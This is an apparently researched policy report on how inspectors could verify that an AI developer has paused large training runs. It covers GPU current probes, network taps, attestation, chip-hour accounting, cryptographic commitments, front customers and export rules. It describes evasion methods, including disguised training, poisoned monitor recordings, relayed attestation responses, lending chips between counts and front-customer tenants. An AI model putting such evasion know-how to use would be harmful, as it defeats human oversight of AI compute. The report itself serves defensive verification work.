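A sensor on one chip's power cable can measure that chip separately from its neighbors. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the samples with 97% accuracy, including those from models absent from its training data. They also recorded 680 samples of four types of disguised training. When trained on some disguises and tested on a type that was new to it, the classifier detected at least 99% of the samples for three types and 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra test raised detection of the fourth type to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

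This approach requires inspectors to anticipate how a developer might cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried starting from the declared work instead. The developer declares every type of work a chip will do, and inspectors record what each type looks like. A monitor then raises an alarm at anything different, so it needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it.

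Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days with a probe on an H200 GPU's cable. The declared activity was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He also recorded training done openly and training hidden in five different ways. A monitoring program split the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each differed from the declared activity. It raised an alarm when three of the last five overlapping windows scored too high.

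The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training, each lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results depend on honest reference recordings. One set trains the monitor to recognize declared work, and another determines the score that triggers an alarm. Kimpson deliberately corrupted each set to test the effect.

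| Problem with the recordings | Effect on the monitor | Would inspectors notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time and prompt reading are missing from both sets | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes, because it reacts to permitted work |
| The same work is missing from the first set, but idle time is in the second | Misses all 188 hidden episodes | Only if they test it with known training |
| The second set contains about 5% training | Misses one kind of hidden training completely | Probably not, because it still flags open training |
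| The first set contains about 7% training | Misses a common form of training completely | Not from its alarms, because it stays quiet |

In the third case, 18 windows of training spoiled a set of 340 good ones, which amounts to a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recording. The absence of an alert therefore doesn't prove that a chip is being used within the rules. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. Spreading them out matters because a simpler version of the monitor, based on recordings from a single day, flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

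An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip was running ordinary scientific and other non-AI programs. Inspectors would have to ask the developer what happened, as nuclear inspectors do when a measurement doesn't match a declaration.

A real data center would be much harder to monitor. Kimpson tested one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not try using one probe for several chips. A large developer would have to declare dozens of models and record new ones as it released them. At one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours, 20,000 probes would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The rate could be higher for busy chips, because the test chip spent less than 30 minutes of the 8.8 hours answering prompts.

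Inspectors could fit fewer probes. If 3,250 of the 20,000 chips were training, 17 probes on randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of covering at least one of them. The developer could avoid the chips with probes, so inspectors would have to fit identical sealed housings to many more chips and leave most of the housings empty. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

Sharing creates a practical problem for inspectors who want to attach a probe to a chip. In a cloud region, the provider owns the servers and would have to let inspectors open them. If the provider later assigned the chip to another customer, the probe would start recording that customer's work. Inspectors would need to stop recording whenever the assignment log showed a change, and destroy any of the other customer's data they had collected by mistake.

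### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes taps on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The design has four steps:

1. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic and sends inspectors only the hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
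2. The operator of the servers stores the traffic itself.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching traffic into isolated computers inside the building.
4. Those computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, repeat the computation that supposedly produced it, and report whether it followed the rules.

The design protects secrets better than giving an inspector a copy of the traffic would, because no customer's data leaves the building. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which would be about $6 million for 20,000 H100s at 2025 prices. The taps alone would not reveal a training run that sent nothing outside, so the design also includes checks on the servers' memory and how they used their capacity.

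Cankaya's proposal is designed for rival countries and assumes that the inspected party owns the hardware. In a cloud region, the provider owns the hardware and the developer has the information needed to repeat the computations, so both would have to cooperate. The tap would also record everything on the link, including other tenants' traffic. The hashes would not reveal the content of that traffic, but a random check could require the provider to load traffic from another tenant, such as a bank, into the isolated computers, and that tenant would have to consent in advance.

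It would be simpler to put the tap on a link that only the developer uses. A leased hall or a cage may already have such a link. In a shared cluster, the provider would have to give the developer separate switches and storage, because the design works only if all communication with the servers passes through the tap.

### Attestation and the location of a chip

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, which is known as attestation. The processor signs with a secret key stored inside it, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the processor is genuine. If the developer's machines could attest that they ran only an approved inference program, inspectors would not need to see any customer's data. Each statement covers one machine, so other tenants would not need to take part.

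Attestation can show what software a machine is running without showing which machine it is. Suppose inspectors send an attestation request to a server in the developer's hall that is secretly training a model. The server forwards the request to another machine, perhaps in a different state, that is running the approved program. That machine returns an accurate response with a genuine signature, and the first server passes it to the inspectors as its own.

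This weakness exists in real systems. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft still in progress, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection while it is being set up. Using software that checks security protocols mathematically, they proved all seven insecure. An attacker could make a user accept evidence from a different machine, without physical access to either one. The resulting entry in the public database of security flaws has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems.

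A related weakness makes location even harder to prove. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) write in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that attested connections of this type don't verify the server's identity, so an attacker can divert them to any server that runs the same software. One compromised machine anywhere in the world could undermine all such connections. The draft recommends attestation after the connection is established, which may prevent relayed answers. Inspectors would then know more about the machine at the other end, but they still wouldn't know which building it was in.

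Someone with physical access to a server may also be able to undermine its attestation. In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone places a small device between a server's memory and its socket to extract secrets. On some Intel processors, the secrets can include the key that signs the attestation. A colocation tenant can physically access its own servers, so inspectors should trust attestation least where the developer supplies the hardware. In a cloud region, the provider's guards keep the developer away from the machines, which reduces the risk as long as the provider is honest.

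*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to prove which organization manages a machine. The organization records each processor's unique number and signs a certificate for it. Anyone who receives an attestation can then check that its number matches the certificate. In tests, this added about five milliseconds. The prototype works with Intel and AMD server processors and an emulated Arm processor, but does not cover AI chips.

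Sakurai assumes the organization is trustworthy, but inspectors can't assume that of a developer or its provider. They could adapt the idea by recording the numbers themselves during a visit and signing their own certificates. If they then queried the server in rack 14, a response from any other machine would carry the wrong number. The certificate would not show whether someone had moved that server since the visit, so inspectors would still need cameras at the doors and a seal on the rack.

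## Ruling out capacity moved between tenants

A developer could pass every check on its own chips while having a model trained on machines that another company rents in the same data center. Inspectors would also have to find out who the work on those machines is for.

### Routes out of the developer's account

The table lists the main ways to move work and where the chips would appear in the provider's records.

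| Route | What happens | How the provider records the chips | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another account | A subsidiary or affiliate of the developer rents chips | As another tenant's | Ownership records and payment details |
| Front customer | A company with no formal tie to the developer rents chips and trains for it | As another tenant's | Its contracts, the source of its money and who receives the model |
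| Sublease | A tenant passes some of its chips on to the developer | As that tenant's | The tenant's own list of customers |
| Training by the provider or a partner | The provider or partner trains a model and hands it over | As the provider's own use, or not at all if the work is elsewhere | Partnership and licensing agreements |
| Inference sent elsewhere | Another company serves the developer's customers, which frees the developer's chips for training | As the developer's, with no change in number | Records of where customers' requests went |

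Sending inference elsewhere differs from the other routes because the training would happen on the developer's declared chips, where sensors or chip readings might detect it. Moving inference this way is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business. For example, Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, which runs the models in accounts that Amazon controls. If many customers switched from Anthropic's own service to Bedrock, Anthropic would need fewer chips and Amazon's own use would rise.

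Inspectors could compare the number of requests the developer answered on its own chips with the number of chips it declared for inference. If requests fell by a third while the chips stayed just as busy, the developer would have to explain what the chips were doing.

### Balancing the chip-hours

For the other routes, inspectors can start with compute accounting, which means checking that known uses add up to all the chip-hours a facility could supply:

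installed chip-hours = developer + other tenants + provider's own use + idle

Inspectors find the installed chip-hours by counting the chips and multiplying by the hours in the period. The figures on the right come from the provider's records. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use as idle, and that definition would work here.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 H100s in one cloud region. The table shows who uses them before and during the developer's pause.

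| Use | Chips before the pause | Chips during the pause | Chip-hours in 30 days of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40,000 | 40,000 | 28.8 million |
| Tenant B | 30,000 | 38,000 | 27.4 million |
| Provider's own use | 25,000 | 20,000 | 14.4 million |
| Idle | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1.4 million |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 72.0 million |

The uses add up to 100,000 chips both times, so inspectors have no shortfall to ask the provider about, as they would if the total were only 97,000. But tenant B has gained 8,000 chips, 5,000 from the provider and 3,000 from the spares, and with those it could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 37 days. If B is a front customer for the developer, the developer has broken its promise even though the uses add up.

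Inspectors therefore need to examine the change in each line as well as the total. B's growth of 27% would not be suspicious by itself. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, or 41% a quarter, and other AI companies may be growing quickly too.

The line for tenant B is easier to check than the line for the provider's own use, because tenant B pays for its chips and there are invoices and bank records. The provider's own use produces no invoice, and a provider that trained a model for the developer could record the work as its own research. This matters most at companies such as Google and SpaceX, which train models themselves. Inspectors would need to see the provider's list of internal projects. If the provider refused, inspectors could ask a senior executive to sign a statement that none of the provider's training was for the developer, though this would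 be much weaker evidence. They could check the line for idle chips with power meters, because an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one.

Subleases can also inflate the total chip count. Suppose Microsoft rents 10,000 chips from a neocloud and subleases them to its own customers. The neocloud lists Microsoft as the user, while Microsoft lists the same chips as part of its capacity. An inspector who added the two companies' totals would count the chips twice, and the false surplus could hide 10,000 missing chips somewhere else. The inspector should count each chip-hour once, under the company that actually used it, and use serial numbers to identify records that refer to the same chip.

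### Checking totals without naming the tenants

A provider may refuse to tell inspectors how much computing each tenant uses, since a rival could learn a lot from the figure. The simplest solution is for a neutral auditor to see the names and give inspectors only the numbers. Alternatively, the provider can give inspectors a cryptographically sealed total for each tenant, and they can check the sum without seeing the individual totals.

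One standard way to seal a number is a Pedersen commitment:

sealed total = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r* mod *p*

Here *m* is the tenant's total chip-hours and *r* is a secret random number. The numbers *g*, *h* and *p* are public, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Including *r* prevents anyone from finding *m* by trying likely values. The provider can't later claim a different total, because finding another *m* and *r* that give the same result would take an impractical amount of computing.

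Multiplying two sealed totals gives a sealed version of their sum, and this makes the following check possible:

1. The provider sends inspectors a sealed total for each tenant, labeled with a code number instead of a name.
2. It privately gives each tenant its own *m* and *r*. The tenant confirms that they match the sealed total and its bill.
3. Inspectors multiply all the sealed totals together. The provider reveals the sum of the chip-hours and the sum of the random numbers, and inspectors confirm that these fit the result.
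4. The provider proves, without opening any seal, that no total is negative. Otherwise it could invent a tenant with minus 5 million chip-hours to cancel out a real one.

Some cryptocurrency exchanges use related methods to let customers check that the exchange has counted their deposits. No one appears to have proposed using them for AI data centers.

An honest tenant would notice if the provider recorded the wrong total for it, but an invented tenant could not complain, and a front customer would confirm whatever the provider wrote. Inspectors could choose some code numbers at random and have the neutral auditor contact the companies they identify.

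The seals can also help inspectors find growing tenants. Dividing a tenant's sealed total for this month by last month's gives a sealed version of the change. The provider could then prove whether each tenant had grown by more than, for example, 1,000 chips, without revealing any tenant's size. In a region with 200 tenants, inspectors might receive code numbers for the six that grew by more than that, and only those six companies would have to answer the auditor's questions.

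This privacy disappears when there are too few tenants. In the worked example, B is the only other customer, so anyone who knows the rest of the balance can work out B's total by subtraction. The provider could combine several buildings into one balance, but inspectors would then find it harder to trace an error to a particular hall.

### Borrowed material and simultaneous inspections

Nuclear inspectors have long worried about "borrowing," in which a country uses the same material to satisfy two inspections. Suppose two plants each declare 50 kilograms of plutonium, but the country has secretly removed 8 kilograms from the first. The operator brings in 8 kilograms from the second plant before inspectors visit the first, then returns it before they visit the second. Inspectors find 50 kilograms at both plants, although the two hold only 92 kilograms in total.

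In a simultaneous inspection, IAEA teams visit plants that hold similar material at the same time, or close enough together that nobody can move the material between visits. Inspectors can also seal the material at one plant until they have checked the next.

A developer could borrow chips in the same way. If it had declared 20,000 chips in each of two halls but kept 4,000 of them at a secret site, it could truck 500 eight-GPU servers between the halls before each inspection. Counting the chips at every site on the same day would expose the shortage, but it would take far more people. Inspecting a developer with 18 declared sites would require 18 teams of four, or 72 inspectors. Counting a random selection of sites on the same day would take fewer inspectors, and would work provided the developer didn't know which sites had been selected.

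Simultaneous counts don't solve the problem in a cloud region, because the provider can lend chips by changing a setting. An hour before an inspection, it could take the extra 8,000 chips from tenant B and list them as spares. B would appear to have its usual 30,000 chips, and the provider could return the 8,000 that afternoon. If inspectors counted chips for one hour a week, B could use the extra chips for the other 167 hours, gaining about 1.3 million chip-hours a week. It could then finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in just over five weeks.

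Inspectors therefore need the protected assignment logs from every site to run continuously and use the same clock. They could then add up the chip-hours for the whole period and match a job that stopped in one cloud with its continuation in another. Same-day counts would still help confirm that the chips in the logs exist.

### Front customers in the chip trade

Export controls provide the best public evidence that companies use intermediaries to obtain AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users. It also maps the ownership structure of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny.

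A provider that only compares customers' names with a blacklist could easily miss a company that has changed its name. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the two companies took a new name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent.

In these cases, researchers and reporters were able to uncover the owners from outside. A front customer for an AI developer would be harder to find. Export control investigators look for a Chinese parent company, but a developer's front customer could be an independent company with its own offices and staff, linked to the developer only by a private contract.

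### American rules on cloud customers' identity

Unlike banks, American cloud providers have no general duty to identify their customers and their customers' owners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed such a duty for foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version, and one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, Biden's order on AI, is no longer in force.

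Congress has considered a different approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign customers who use restricted American technology over a network. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 doesn't explicitly cover remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law.

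A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A similar provision would be useful in a pause agreement, because a provider that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to report a customer.

The Commerce Department acted on remote access before the Senate did. Its rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had previously concluded, in 2009, that export controls did not apply to cloud computing, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

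According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a seller to get a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing "to or for" companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so operating through a local subsidiary doesn't avoid it.

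Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. In 90 days, these could complete about a quarter of a 10^25 FLOP training run. The limit applies to the combined total at data centers linked to work as one, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between them. It also applies when a data center changes from a permitted use to a prohibited one.

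A pause agreement could borrow most of this and replace the list of countries with the developer's name. Each provider would have to find out whether any tenant with more than about 760 H100s was computing "to or for" the developer. The word "for" seems broad enough to include a front customer. The knowledge requirement is a weakness, because a provider can avoid knowing by asking few questions. American export law partly deals with this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and the agreement should do the same.

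None of these laws or proposals appears to cover an American developer that trains through an American front customer in Indiana. The new rule could change, because BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. For now, inspectors would depend on contracts between the developer and its providers.

### Owners, payers and recipients

Those contracts could require a neutral auditor to check who owns each large or fast-growing tenant. The auditor may have no register to consult, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their owners to the government. The auditor would then have to ask the tenant for its shareholder list and compare it with tax and loan documents. A 25% ownership threshold would be too high, because a developer that held 10% of a small company and promised it future business could have plenty of influence over it.

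The auditor may learn more from payments. At $3 per chip-hour, tenant B's extra 8,000 chips would cost about $17 million a month. If B were a two-year-old company with annual sales of $5 million, the auditor would ask where the money came from. The developer might have paid B directly, invested in it, bought its data at an inflated price, or paid in advance for a license to a model that did not exist yet. The auditor should add up all these payments from at least a year before the pause and during the pause itself.

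Lenders could help by forbidding borrowers to supply computing for a paused developer's training. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, relays a report that Citi and JPMorgan took a similar step by adding terms on American chip export rules to a loan for Bridge Data Centres. Banks often require borrowers to send them accounts and major contracts, and they can demand early repayment if a borrower breaks the terms. But a front customer that rents chips with its investors' money may have no loan.

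The most direct evidence of a secret run is who receives the trained model. The run is of little use to the developer unless the developer gets the finished model, or at least enough of its answers to train another one. The transfer would be easy to miss, because a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in less than half an hour.

Inspectors could instead check the models that the developer uses. On the first day of the pause, the developer would give them a hash of every model it has. Later, inspectors would pick models in service at random and compare their hashes with the originals. If a model had no matching hash, somebody would have trained or modified it since the pause began, and the developer would have to show where it came from. Inspectors would need to allow for harmless changes, such as storing the same model in a more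 compact number format. Nobody appears to have proposed such a register for a single developer's pause.

A patient developer could defeat this check by leaving the new model with the front customer until the pause ended. The developer would still need people to design the training run and fix problems, and they would probably be its own engineers. The auditor could ask the tenant which people had logged in to its machines. Inspectors could ask the developer's training staff what they had been working on, especially anyone who still worked nights and weekends while supposedly having nothing to train.

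### Verified compute disclosures

Lifland wants AI companies to make "verified compute allocation disclosures," and Dean and Larsen propose a procedure for producing them. These two proposals, both from November 2026, would give inspectors a much better record of the developer's own computing.

Each entry in the company's log would give the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research, the log would also identify the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer requests, it would also record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trained on the result. The log would include the text itself only if the customer's contract allowed it. Software and staff would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

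Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not contributing to more capable AI. Larger projects would be more likely to be selected. Suppose a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents puts 11% of its computing into this category, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, and hides a training run on 3,250 chips there. The run would have about a 41% chance of appearing in one sample of 30, and about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in the six reports published over roughly 90 days. These odds hold only if the company lets someone else draw the sample and a reader would recognize the project as training from its description.

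However, the log would not help auditors find hidden computing, because they could confirm every entry and still miss a job that ran in tenant B's account.

Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state that the company is not using outside computing to get around its limits. They want the company to publish this statement where a false one would carry a penalty, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in its financial reports. They expect the prospect of liability to make the chief executive and board check the figures more carefully. They acknowledge that executives may lie and that employees may conspire without the executives' knowledge.

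Lifland also warns that a company could use other companies' released models for its own AI research. A developer that had paused could pay a rival for millions of hours of work by AI agents and keep improving its training methods. No chip would change tenants, and the rival would honestly record the work as serving a customer. Whether this would break the promise depends on its wording. If the promise covers research, inspectors should ask for the developer's bills from other AI companies as well as from cloud providers.

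### The claimed 6% error

Dean and Larsen's estimate of about 6% error assumes measures beyond this basic procedure. They think the basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They also published their plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6% is best treated as a target for auditors to test.

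Whether 6% is good enough depends on how much computing it applies to. The table uses the number of H100s needed to finish each run in 90 days, which is 3,250 for 10^25 operations and 32,500 for 10^26.

| Computing under audit | 6% of it | Could it hide a 10^25 run? | Could it hide a 10^26 run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s | 2,400 | No | No |
| 100,000 H100s | 6,000 | Yes | No |
| 1.7 million H100s | 102,000 | Yes, about 31 | Yes, about three |

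An audit with a 6% error could rule out a 10^25 FLOP training run only if the developer had fewer than about 54,000 H100s. If it had 1.7 million, the error would have to be below 0.2%. Inspectors also can't treat the 6% as a limit on all cheating unless the audit covers outside computing. If the audit covers only the developer's 40,000 chips in the worked example, tenant B's extra 8,000 chips are in addition to the 6%.

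An accuracy of 0.2% is less unrealistic for counting chip-hours than for classifying what they were used for. Dean and Larsen concede that there is no precise definition of research that makes AI more capable, so two honest auditors could disagree about hundreds of projects. Chip-hours are much easier to count because providers bill for them. Checking a developer's promise to stop all large training runs would mainly require an exact count and a reliable way to recognize training, while checking a promise to reduce its research would depend much more on how auditors classified each job.

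Unexplained chip-hours would not prove a violation either. In 2005 the operator of Sellafield, a British nuclear site, reported that about 30 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for in its annual figures, nearly four times the IAEA's significant quantity. The operator blamed uncertainty in its measurements, and no evidence emerged that anyone had stolen the material. Inspectors of computing clusters should investigate a gap before accusing anyone, starting with broken machines and late log entries. They should be more suspicious if the gap appears in the same place every month.

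### Resale of paused capacity

During a pause, many transfers of capacity between tenants would be innocent. Anthropic, for example, would want to recover some of its minimum payments, perhaps by transferring its chips to someone else where its contracts allowed. A pause agreement that treated every transfer as suspicious would leave expensive hardware idle and make developers less willing to pause.

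Suppose the developer in the worked example resells 15,000 of its 40,000 chips to a drug company for $3 per chip-hour. It recovers about $32 million a month, and the balance shows 25,000 chips for the developer and 15,000 for a new tenant. Inspectors would want to know that the sale was real. The developer should give them the serial numbers and the exact handover time in advance, and the provider should confirm that the developer can no longer log in to the machines or read their storage. The buyer should also agree not to give the developer any model it trains on the chips.

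The auditor can also check the price. If the drug company paid $0.50 when others paid $3, the developer would be giving it a discount of about $27 million a month. There might be a good reason for the discount, such as a glut of chips after several developers paused at once, but it could also be a payment for secret training. The auditor should therefore compare the price with what other buyers paid in the same month.

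Inspectors can't settle whether the developer may sell chips to rival AI companies, so the parties need to decide this before the pause. A rival could lawfully use the 15,000 chips to train its next model, and the developer would have kept its promise while the total amount of training stayed the same. AI Futures Project's option of requiring companies to use all their computing for inference would not prevent this if only the developer had agreed to it, because the developer would no longer own the chips. A ban on such sales would be easy to check if the developer sold the chips directly, but harder if it returned them to a provider that then chose its own customers.

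Tenant B also deserves fair treatment, because it never agreed to a pause and may simply be growing. Inspectors could give less attention to growth that B contracted for before anyone proposed the pause, unless other evidence connected B with the developer. For other growth, a neutral auditor could ask about owners, payments and recipients, and tell inspectors only whether it found a link to the developer.

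If B refuses to answer, it would be fairer to record its growth as unresolved than to count all 8,000 of its extra chips as unexplained, which is how inspectors would treat racks that a provider refused to let them check. The developer has no power to make B cooperate, and B might be a competitor that would like to see the developer accused of cheating. Inspectors could instead look for evidence on the developer's side, in its bank statements and in interviews with its engineers. The provider could also offer new capacity only to tenants that had agreed in their contracts to answer such questions, which would gradually reduce the number that could refuse.
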